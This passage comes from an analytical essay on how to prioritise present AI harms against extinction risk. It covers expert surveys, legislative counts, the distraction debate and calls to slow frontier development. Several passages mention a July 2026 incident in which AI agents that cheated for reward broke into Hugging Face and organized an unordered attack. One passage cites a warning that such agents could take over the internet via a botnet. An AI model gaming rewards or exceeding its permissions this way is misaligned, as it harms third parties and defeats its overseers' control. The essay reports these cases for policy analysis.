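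Cost-benefit analysis doesn't rank either kind of risk above the other as a whole. A cheap audit of welfare software and an expensive programme to prevent engineered pandemics might both be worth their cost, and a badly designed version of either might not be.

### Neglect and early work

Supporters of long-term work also argue that too few people do it. Ord observes that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure its technologies don't destroy it. The first projects in a small field are often the most valuable because nobody has yet done the obvious things. In a simple model where each doubling of a field's spending does the same amount of good, an extra $1 million does nearly 100 times as much good in a field that spends $10 million a year as in an equally important field that spends $1 billion.

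The argument from neglect is weakest where it assumes that the two kinds of risk are equally important. People may neglect a subject because they can do little useful work on it. Neglect can also end. Brundage's estimate of how little AI policy work dealt with highly capable systems dates from 2017, long before company leaders began warning of extinction. Some present harms are just as neglected. For example, a small country may have no independent auditor for its welfare software, and the first one could do a lot of good.

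AI as Normal Technology suggests that governments prepare too little for rare disasters because voters reward spending on relief more than spending on preparation. But the newsletter also says that people get used to damage that is gradual and widespread, such as the decline of news organizations as readers turn to chatbots. Neglect can therefore be a reason to work on either kind of risk.

The case for starting early is that some research takes years, and people may not have those years once the danger is obvious. The usual objection is that early researchers may work on the wrong problem. Suppose a project that starts now has a 20 per cent chance of applying to the systems developers eventually build, while one that starts in ten years has an 80 per cent chance. The early project is better only if its results, when they apply, are more than four times as useful as the later project's.

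The July 2026 break-in provides some evidence for both sides. Early work had identified the underlying problem, cheating for reward, but OpenAI still missed it in its own agents. Early work seems most likely to be useful when its value doesn't depend on a particular AI design, as with training inspectors or requiring companies to report accidents.

### Certainty, feedback and Mars

People who put present harms first often point out that these harms are certain. An auditor can name the families who wrongly lost their benefits and check that they got the money back. Someone who ranks risks by expected loss will reply that the calculation already includes this certainty, since it counts the hospital project's 10,000 lives in full.

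Expected loss, however, leaves out how likely each project is to save anyone, which many people care about. At a 5 per cent risk, the extinction project has one chance in 2,000 of preventing extinction, and otherwise it saves nobody. At 0.001 per cent, it has one chance in 10 million. Caution can favour either project, since a person who wants to be sure of doing some good will choose the hospital project, while one who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome may choose the extinction project.

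Even when a harm is certain, an attempt to remedy it may fail. An auditor can prove that a program is biased, for instance, but a minister may ignore her report. The hospital project in the example is certain to save lives only by assumption.

People can also learn more easily from work on present risks. If a correction to hospital software doesn't help, the staff will soon see that patients are still getting the wrong doses, and they can try something else. People trying to prevent extinction get no such feedback, because humanity could survive next year whether their project worked, failed, or was never necessary.

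The reply is Grey and Segerie's point that nobody would be left to learn from extinction either. Researchers can also get partial feedback from smaller failures. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a set of safeguards had failed, and OpenAI could test new ones against the same behaviour. That feedback helps prevent similar break-ins, but it is less useful for judging whether the same safeguards would contain a far more capable system.

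Ng's comparison of worries about superintelligence with worries about overpopulation on Mars is mainly about timing. It makes sense if the problem is remote, if people will notice it coming, and if people living closer to the time will be better able to solve it. All three conditions hold for Mars, where nobody lives and the population couldn't become too large without many years of visible growth.

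Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe or eat there. His comparison fits the present better in one respect, because several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. But it assumes that they are likely to succeed, which Ng doubted. If they are, the sudden rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that people could get little warning, though solving puzzles isn't dangerous in itself.

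### Victims and justice

The argument from justice for putting short-term risks first depends on who is in danger and who put them there, which a calculation of expected loss leaves out. When a government's faulty program takes away a family's benefits, the government has wronged that family, and the family can demand that it put this right. Many such families were already badly off. On this view, an obligation to people one has wronged comes before a chance to help others, even if the others are more numerous.

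In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked specialists who was most vulnerable to AI's harms and who was most responsible for dealing with them. The specialists rated users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks, but gave the affected public only minimal or moderate responsibility for most of those risks. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. One specialist pointed out that a biased lending program may hurt a bank, but it does much more harm to the person denied a loan.

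One objection is that future victims are real even if nobody can name them yet. A factory that buries poison wrongs the children who will drink it in twenty years, although nobody knows who they will be. If AI companies expose everyone to a risk of death without consent, that is also an injustice, and it would affect the poor as well as the rich. Justice can therefore be a reason to restrain the developers of advanced AI. But an injustice is easier to establish when a ministry has already harmed someone than when a company's product might do so.

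Another response is to include justice in the calculation by giving extra weight to the people society treats worst. If each of the 10,000 lives in the hospital project counted ten times, the extinction project would rank higher only at probabilities above 0.125 per cent, instead of 0.0125 per cent. The institute's sceptics, who put the probability at 0.12 per cent, would then very slightly prefer the hospital project, while its worried group would still choose the extinction project by a wide margin. Even a large weight therefore matters less than the disagreement about probability. But many people who argue from justice would reject the exercise, because they think of a wrong as something to stop rather than something to weigh against other harms.

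### A matrix and its critics

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, hoped that the two sides could argue more productively if they used ordinary risk management methods. They drew a risk matrix, a chart that places each risk by its likelihood and impact. They rated extinction from runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, bias and discrimination as extremely likely but with less impact than extinction, and environmental damage from data centres as very likely with low or medium impact. They offered these ratings as an illustration and thought that proper analysis might change them a good deal.

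Companies use such charts to deal with different risks at once. Sætra and Danaher give the example of a chemical manufacturer that faces spills now and a threat to its whole business later because it uses so much carbon. Its managers can prevent spills while they plan to change the business. They can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it. A company that accepts the warning about extinction might therefore still tolerate that risk for now.

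A matrix makes people state their assumptions, but it can't rank the two projects in the example. "Low likelihood" could mean 5 per cent or 0.001 per cent, and the extinction project saves 5,000 times as many lives at the higher figure. Two people could therefore put extinction in the same box and disagree about which project to fund.

Sætra and Danaher explain that some critics reject the matrix for a different reason: they see choosing which risks to chart, and claiming to measure them objectively, as political acts. Moving extinction to a lower box wouldn't answer their objection, because merely listing it beside discrimination may seem to support the people who talk about extinction and the future they want. Bender called those people "not natural allies" of people who work on present harms, and Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have linked longtermism to an ideology rooted in eugenics.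 Sætra and Danaher doubt that critics with these views would sit down to agree on a matrix.

They suggest separating how large a risk is from the political effects of discussing it. This is useful because whether AI could kill everyone doesn't depend on the motives of those who warn about it. But the political effects can matter even if the estimate of the risk is right, for example if the warning helps large companies write rules in their own favour or, as the next section discusses, draws attention away from present harms. Sætra and Danaher think the two sides might still work together on measures they both want, such as audits of algorithms or bans on military uses of AI.

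### What 272 experts thought

MIT's *Delphi findings* plots 24 AI risks by their expected severity and their likelihood of causing significant harm, in something close to a risk matrix based on expert opinion. The ratings come from the survey by Saeri and colleagues, who used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

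For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures specific to AI, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones. Assuming no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

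| Risk | Chance of catastrophe within five years, without new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

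"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and designing weapons, whether a criminal uses them or the AI causes harm on its own. This category overlaps with the second row, and the half-point gap between the two is too small to show which is greater.

Assuming practical measures are taken, the experts gave discrimination and loss of privacy each between a 5 and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, in the same range as misaligned AI, though neither was among the five risks with the highest average severity. These chances are surprisingly high for harms usually described as short-term and limited. The experts' written reasons and the scale help to explain them.

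One expert on discrimination estimated that, without new measures, there was a 70 per cent chance of "substantial" harm, a 30 per cent chance of "severe" harm and no chance of catastrophe. Another thought it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year with practical measures. At that rate, losses would reach the survey's financial threshold for a catastrophe, $100 billion, in five years. An expert on privacy thought catastrophes were possible but rare, because they would require someone to link data from several sectors and exploit it for a long time.

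The threshold for a catastrophe is very broad. It covers more than a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses, systemic oppression around the world or a global loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so meeting one of these criteria was enough. If a life is valued at $10 million, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the million required when the harm is physical. Two risks with the same score could therefore differ greatly in how many people they would kill.

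The percentages are averages of personal judgements, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as measured frequencies. The experts specialized in AI risks and had no proven record as forecasters. Some volunteered, and volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. Each expert rated only subjects they knew, so 163 were qualified to judge the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 to judge environmental harm. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, though one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

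Combining the scores would also be a mistake. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. But the risks probably aren't independent, since one cyberattack could count under several headings, and nobody asked the experts for a combined figure.

The survey gives some support to concerns about dangerous capabilities and misaligned AI, because specialists rated both risks highly even over only five years. It doesn't show that long-term risks should come before short-term ones, because every estimate ends in 2030 and several of the highest-rated risks, such as cyberattacks and false information, already cause harm. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, no more than 27 per cent chose any one risk.

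A funder would learn more from how much action reduces each risk. Practical measures cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misaligned AI, which are among the largest reductions in the survey. However, Saeri and colleagues note that higher risks have more room to fall, and that experts may have imagined different measures. They also didn't ask what the measures would cost, so we can't tell from their figures whether the next million dollars would do more good if spent on testing frontier models or on auditing welfare software.

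## Whether concern about future catastrophe draws attention from present harm

Critics of warnings about extinction often object to the warnings' effects as well as their accuracy. They think a hearing on superintelligence, for example, takes the place of one on biased software.

### The charge

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand, in a passage that the philosopher Huw Price quotes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

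Gebru, Bender and two colleagues had made the charge that March, in a statement for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the pause letter's proposals, including watermarks on synthetic content, but thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. That is too harsh, since the letter included questions about machine-made propaganda and lost jobs. Their complaint about emphasis is fairer, because a pause in training would have done little for an artist whose work was already in the training data.

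*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, explains how concern about extinction might draw attention from present harm. Governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They also expect some rules for the two kinds of risk to conflict. For example, a government that restricts the release of open models to prevent a rogue AI may make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies. They want some research on extinction to continue, but don't think extinction by AI should be a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war.

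The political analyst Ian Bremmer repeated this criticism in September 2026. GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026) reports that he contrasts p(doom), the probability that AI ends civilization, with p(crisis), the near-certainty that it will contribute to dangerous events soon. His examples include cyberattacks, market disruption and biological weapons. Many of the people who warn about extinction also worry about biological weapons, so his list of neglected dangers is quite different from Gebru's.

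The critics make three separate claims:

- The public worries less about present harms after hearing about extinction.
- Lawmakers and funders give present harms less time and money.
- Companies use talk of extinction to get the rules they want.

A survey can test whether public concern falls, but it can't show how a committee spends its time or why a company supports a bill.

### What headlines do to public concern

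Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about the public in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about its immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

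In the three experiments, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after adjustment for the number of tests.

| Rating | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
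|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May)* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harm would be significant (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May)* | +0.11* |

The headlines made participants more likely to think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and most measures of concern about present harms stayed level or rose slightly. They also still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

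The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also fairly large: as a share of its scale, it was about two-thirds the size of February's rise in belief that AI could cause existential harm. But it didn't recur in June, when the sample was bigger. The June figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which includes a small distraction effect but excludes one as large as May's.

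The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about how people divide limited time. A participant can rate two dangers equally high, but an editor who gives more space to one has less for the other. The control group had also lived through the 2023 publicity about AI catastrophe. If that publicity had already reduced concern about bias, it would have done so in every group, and the experiments could not have detected it. Researchers would need to question people repeatedly over several years to find such a slow change.

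*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that concern about future catastrophe simply distracts individuals from present harm, but do not show how it affects funding, regulation or institutional agendas.

### Laws, meetings and grants

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of what US lawmakers pay attention to. It covers 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals as well as enacted laws, and records which ones mention each of the 24 risks from the expert survey described earlier. The last column counts documents that also describe clear measures against the risk, usually in at least a paragraph.

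| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
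| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Only about 6 per cent of the documents mention an AI system that pursues its own goals, the danger closest to the usual extinction story. Dangerous capabilities come up far more often, but some of them, such as hacking, also matter today. The present harms that can most plausibly be called neglected are damage to the environment and to jobs. AI systems that pursue their own goals get too little coverage in these documents to have displaced much discussion of those harms.

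The count has serious limits. The researchers used a language model to classify the documents, after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents. The count also gives a forgotten proposal the same weight as a law. Above all, the totals combine six years, so they can't show whether discrimination received less attention after the warnings of spring 2023, as the critics claim.

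Military uses and the promotion of AI may have drawn more of Congress's attention from present harms than concern about extinction did. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 AI-related provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them in annual defence acts. They mainly commissioned studies, supported research or brought people together, and fewer dealt with any risk or harm. Bremmer attributes the lack of effective regulation partly to the Trump administration's focus on winning a race with China.

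According to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026), the only major federal law directly about AI is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It addresses a present harm, the sharing of intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent.

State laws follow a similar pattern. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 AI laws that states enacted in the first half of the year, 14 of them on companion chatbots. California and New York had passed safety laws for frontier models in 2025, and only Illinois was about to join them. Broad protection against algorithmic discrimination nearly collapsed in the same period, and Colorado greatly narrowed the law it had passed in 2024. One new frontier law is too few to explain this change, though a critic could point out that protection against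 a present harm weakened while regulation of frontier models grew. Brennen suggests that the change was influenced by President Trump's December 2025 order, which told officials to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. The order exempted some subjects, including child safety, and states then passed more laws on those subjects.

The best evidence that attention has been diverted comes from international meetings. At the UK's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, sudden advances in capability and loss of control, and only one dealt with harms to society such as unfairness. The organisers said that existing international and national bodies were better placed to handle those harms. That division of work is reasonable if the other bodies do handle them. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, covered dangerous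 models but also discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses.

Lawmakers can also discuss present harms and future catastrophe at the same meeting. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 at which members raised fake pornography and leaks of government data alongside fears of destruction.

There is very little evidence about research funding. The Ford Foundation, a major funder of work on present harms, gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the extinction statement. DAIR therefore kept this support, and received about 65 per cent more per year. But two grants are not evidence about funders as a group, and the second may have been planned before the statement, since foundations often plan grants long in advance. A proper test would compare grants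 for both kinds of work over many years, and estimate what funders would have given if nobody had warned about extinction.

### Whether companies gain from talk of extinction

*Nature*'s editors claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Gebru's charge of regulatory capture, quoted earlier, is instead that large companies get rules that suit them. Companies hoping to avoid regulation would oppose safety bills, while companies hoping to burden smaller rivals would support them. If a critic treats both opposition and support as proof of bad faith, no position a company took could count as evidence against the accusation.

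Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI opposed earlier bills on the safety of frontier models, then endorsed the one in Illinois. That bill follows the laws in California and New York but also requires outside audits from 2028. OpenAI described the process as reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole market. Its change of position is consistent with regulatory capture, with sincere concern, and with a wish to follow one set of rules instead of several. The bill's scope offers some evidence about which explanation is right. It applies to developers of the most advanced models, so a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would escape the audits, but one that hoped to train its own frontier model might have to undergo them.

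There is better evidence that the industry has had the opportunity to influence lawmakers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This supports the critics' worry about who gets heard, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction led senators to invite the companies, since they would probably have invited the makers of ChatGPT anyway.

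In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR argue that company labs use pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They point to the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call toothless. This fits their argument, because a company that truly feared extinction might be expected to want binding rules. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract people from present harms. But it questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent, and argues that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the surge of interest and investment.

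Many people who warn about extinction have no stake in these companies. Brauner and Chan, who helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, report in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. This is good evidence against the suggestion that companies invented the warning, though companies can still profit from a warning that others give sincerely. The industry is also divided. The head of Google DeepMind signed the statement, while Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, co-wrote the Noema essay against making extinction a priority.

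Lobbying records would be better evidence of motive than speeches, because they can show which clauses a company tried to add or remove. If a company warned about extinction in public while privately working to weaken audit requirements, the critics would have a strong case.

### The reverse charge

Attention to familiar harms could also delay preparation for larger ones. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management aimed for at most one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the true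 rate was about one in 100. For AI that might kill everyone, Price suggests a limit no higher than the risk in commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

By that standard, *Nature*'s editors needed overwhelming evidence to dismiss the warnings, and Price thinks they can't have had it. His rule is a strong objection to ignoring a danger, but it doesn't determine how much attention the danger should get. An airline, for example, can take a rare fault seriously by assigning two engineers to study it, without taking anyone off routine maintenance.

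A forum post, *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, states the reverse charge more bluntly. It claims that laws already cover present harms but few cover threats on the scale of extinction. The federal count is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that work on privacy or fraud stopped anyone from writing rules about loss of control. The original charge lacks the same kind of causal evidence.

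Richards and colleagues deny that attention to known harms could hinder efforts to prevent extinction. They argue that an AI system would have no reason to get rid of people until machines ran the mines, power stations and chip factories it depended on, and that people would have many chances to intervene before then. But a committee that spends an hour on deepfakes has an hour less for everything else, so their argument works only if later warnings are clear and people act on them. OpenAI failed to act on the signs that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face, which is a reason to doubt that people would act on such warnings.

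### Dealing with both at once

Brauner and Chan answer both charges by comparing AI to climate change. Governments have to deal with today's air pollution and natural disasters while trying to prevent worse weather later, and few people would tell them to choose one. Brauner and Chan argue that AI's present and future harms share some causes. One is the gap between what developers intend and what their systems do. For example, a health system wanted to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but its program measured need by past spending. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the program discriminated against them. Another shared cause is pressure to save money or beat competitors. The Dutch tax authority automated its checks for efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

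The comparison with climate change also shows that some remedies address only one of the harms that share a cause. Closing a coal-fired power station reduces both soot and carbon dioxide, but fitting it with a filter removes only the soot. Similarly, a better measure of medical need would help Black patients without making a superintelligence any safer. Brauner and Chan accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on future ones, and they recommend measures more likely to help with both, such as independent audits of AI companies and more public money for safety research.

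Even those measures serve both purposes only if lawmakers write them that way. Illinois aimed its audits at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so they would not catch faulty software in a welfare office. The state could train inspectors for both jobs, but it would need another law to have them check the welfare office's software.

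## How far unpredictability should set priorities

Legislators have to decide what to do now, even if nobody can say when a dangerous capability will arrive or how the system that has it will behave. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". A law based on weak evidence may do nothing useful or stop something harmless, but if legislators wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for US policymakers, recommends asking anyone with a proposal what evidence would change their mind and whether they expect that evidence to arrive in time to act on it.

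People have answered the dilemma in four ways. Some want governments to act before there is proof, at least where the harm would be permanent. Some would rather prepare to recover from whatever happens. Some want to write rules now that take effect only when tests find a particular capability. Others look for measures that people with opposite forecasts can support. A government can do all four, but each takes money and parliamentary time from the others.

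### Acting before there is proof

Under the precautionary principle, people shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible harm. Governments adopted a version of it for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, says that applying the principle to AI might mean strict rules for frontier developers, long testing before release, or a ban on some kinds of research.

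Its best defence comes from economics. An irreversible decision takes away the chance to decide differently later, and economists call the value of that chance "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 using the example of a developer who wants to build on wild land. He can build next year instead, but nobody can make the land wild again once he has built, so he has a reason to wait that a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

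Suppose a company's new system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and worth $100 billion, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of $500 billion. Releasing it now is worth $40 billion on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500), so a regulator who had to decide today would allow it. But suppose a year of testing would show whether the system was safe, and delaying a safe system would cost $5 billion in lost benefits. The regulator could then wait and allow the release only if the system was safe, which would be worth $85.5 billion on average (0.9 × 95). The other rows change one assumption each.

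| Assumption | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent and the tests would reveal it | $40 billion | $85.5 billion |
| The tests miss half of the dangerous systems | $40 billion | $60.5 billion |
| The tests reveal nothing, and the company releases the system anyway | $40 billion | $35.5 billion |
| People can undo the harm for $10 billion | $89 billion | $85.5 billion |

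Even poor tests can justify a delay if the harm would be permanent. The delay is wasted if people learn nothing during it or could easily repair the damage.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar reason for changing his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone effectively. He compared studying them to make later systems safe to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument applies to research on the models, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to train inspectors and draft laws, which doesn't require capable models.

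### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text, which 1,224 of them had signed. They wrote that the companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that society might need "the option to buy time". As Mowshowitz points out, they asked the US government to help build the means to slow down later, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

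A company can't easily create that option alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to two prisoners who each gain by betraying the other, though both would do better if they cooperated. A company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its customers without making anyone much safer. Governments have more power, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already order American companies to slow down with hardly any preparation, though preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

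Amodei went further than the letter and called for slower progress now. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said companies would keep training models but take long enough to make them safe.

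Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't back any particular policy. The two most important governments were unhelpful. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

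Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. The delay was at least six weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei said it wasn't a response to any incident. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. During the wait, staff may use the model only for safety research.

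Six weeks is about a ninth of one year, and Amodei had hoped for a year or two. He accepted that the delay was small in a race where American companies are often only a few months apart. It was also shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Still, a leading company gives something up by delaying, so the delay is better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than another essay would be. It can't show whether a coordinated slowdown would work, because Anthropic's rivals were free to carry on.

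In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own speed. He agrees that the race is harmful, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Amodei partly agrees. Diario TI reports that he considers self-regulation insufficient, since one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone, and that he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

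### When delay is dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Taken literally, he argued, the principle forbids every course of action, because each one carries some risk of serious harm. A government that bans a new medicine protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

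Delaying AI has dangers of this kind. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to make most major diseases curable within 5 to 10 years. If AI would save a million lives a year and a pause delayed it by three months, 250,000 more people would die. *Radical Optionality* adds that strict rules may drive developers to countries with less oversight.

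Delay might even increase the risk of extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) studied how faster progress in technology as a whole shortens the time people spend at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 4.9 per cent over 50 years and about 2.5 per cent over 25. Faster growth also makes people richer sooner, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. But the result applies when all technology speeds up together, whereas Amodei wants capabilities to advance more slowly while safety research continues at full speed. The calculation also assumes that risk builds up with the time spent at a stage. If the danger comes from taking the next step unprepared, getting through the stage faster won't reduce it.

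Legislators can also choose to pass no law yet. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, published an argument for keeping that option open, based on how companies value the right to invest later. In a new market, a law may target the wrong problem, and waiting shows where the real problems are. The same theory supports delaying the release of AI, but here the law is the mistake to avoid. To choose between the two delays, a legislator has to ask whether a bad law or a bad release would be harder to undo. Parliaments can repeal bad laws, though they often don't, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The case for waiting to legislate is therefore weak for the release of model weights and stronger for, say, a rule about how chatbots describe themselves.

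In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein still defended a narrower version of precaution for catastrophic and irreversible harms, partly because of the value of keeping options open. That version needs some limit, or a tiny chance of a vast harm would override everything else. Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), where an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. However little the man believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

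Probabilities that nobody can estimate are no better as a guide to priorities. If we have no idea how likely a pause in AI development is to prevent extinction, we may also have no idea how likely it is to cause extinction, perhaps by giving a less careful developer the lead.

One remedy is to ignore any risk below a fixed level, such as one in a million, but the result depends on how people divide up the risks. A thousand separate one-in-a-million scenarios add up to a risk of about one in a thousand, yet the rule would ignore every one of them. It is more useful to ask for evidence about the steps that would lead to catastrophe, as Breakthrough Journal does when it urges people to examine the actual pathways. Investigators watched part of one pathway in July, when agents organized an attack that nobody had ordered, but nobody has seen anything like the early stages of a paperclip catastrophe.

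The objection also applies only to tiny probabilities. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is far from tiny, and so is the 0.12 per cent that the sceptics in the 2023 exercise gave. Someone who rejects those figures has to argue that they are badly founded, because even a one-in-800 risk that everyone dies would be intolerable if it were real.

### Preparing to recover

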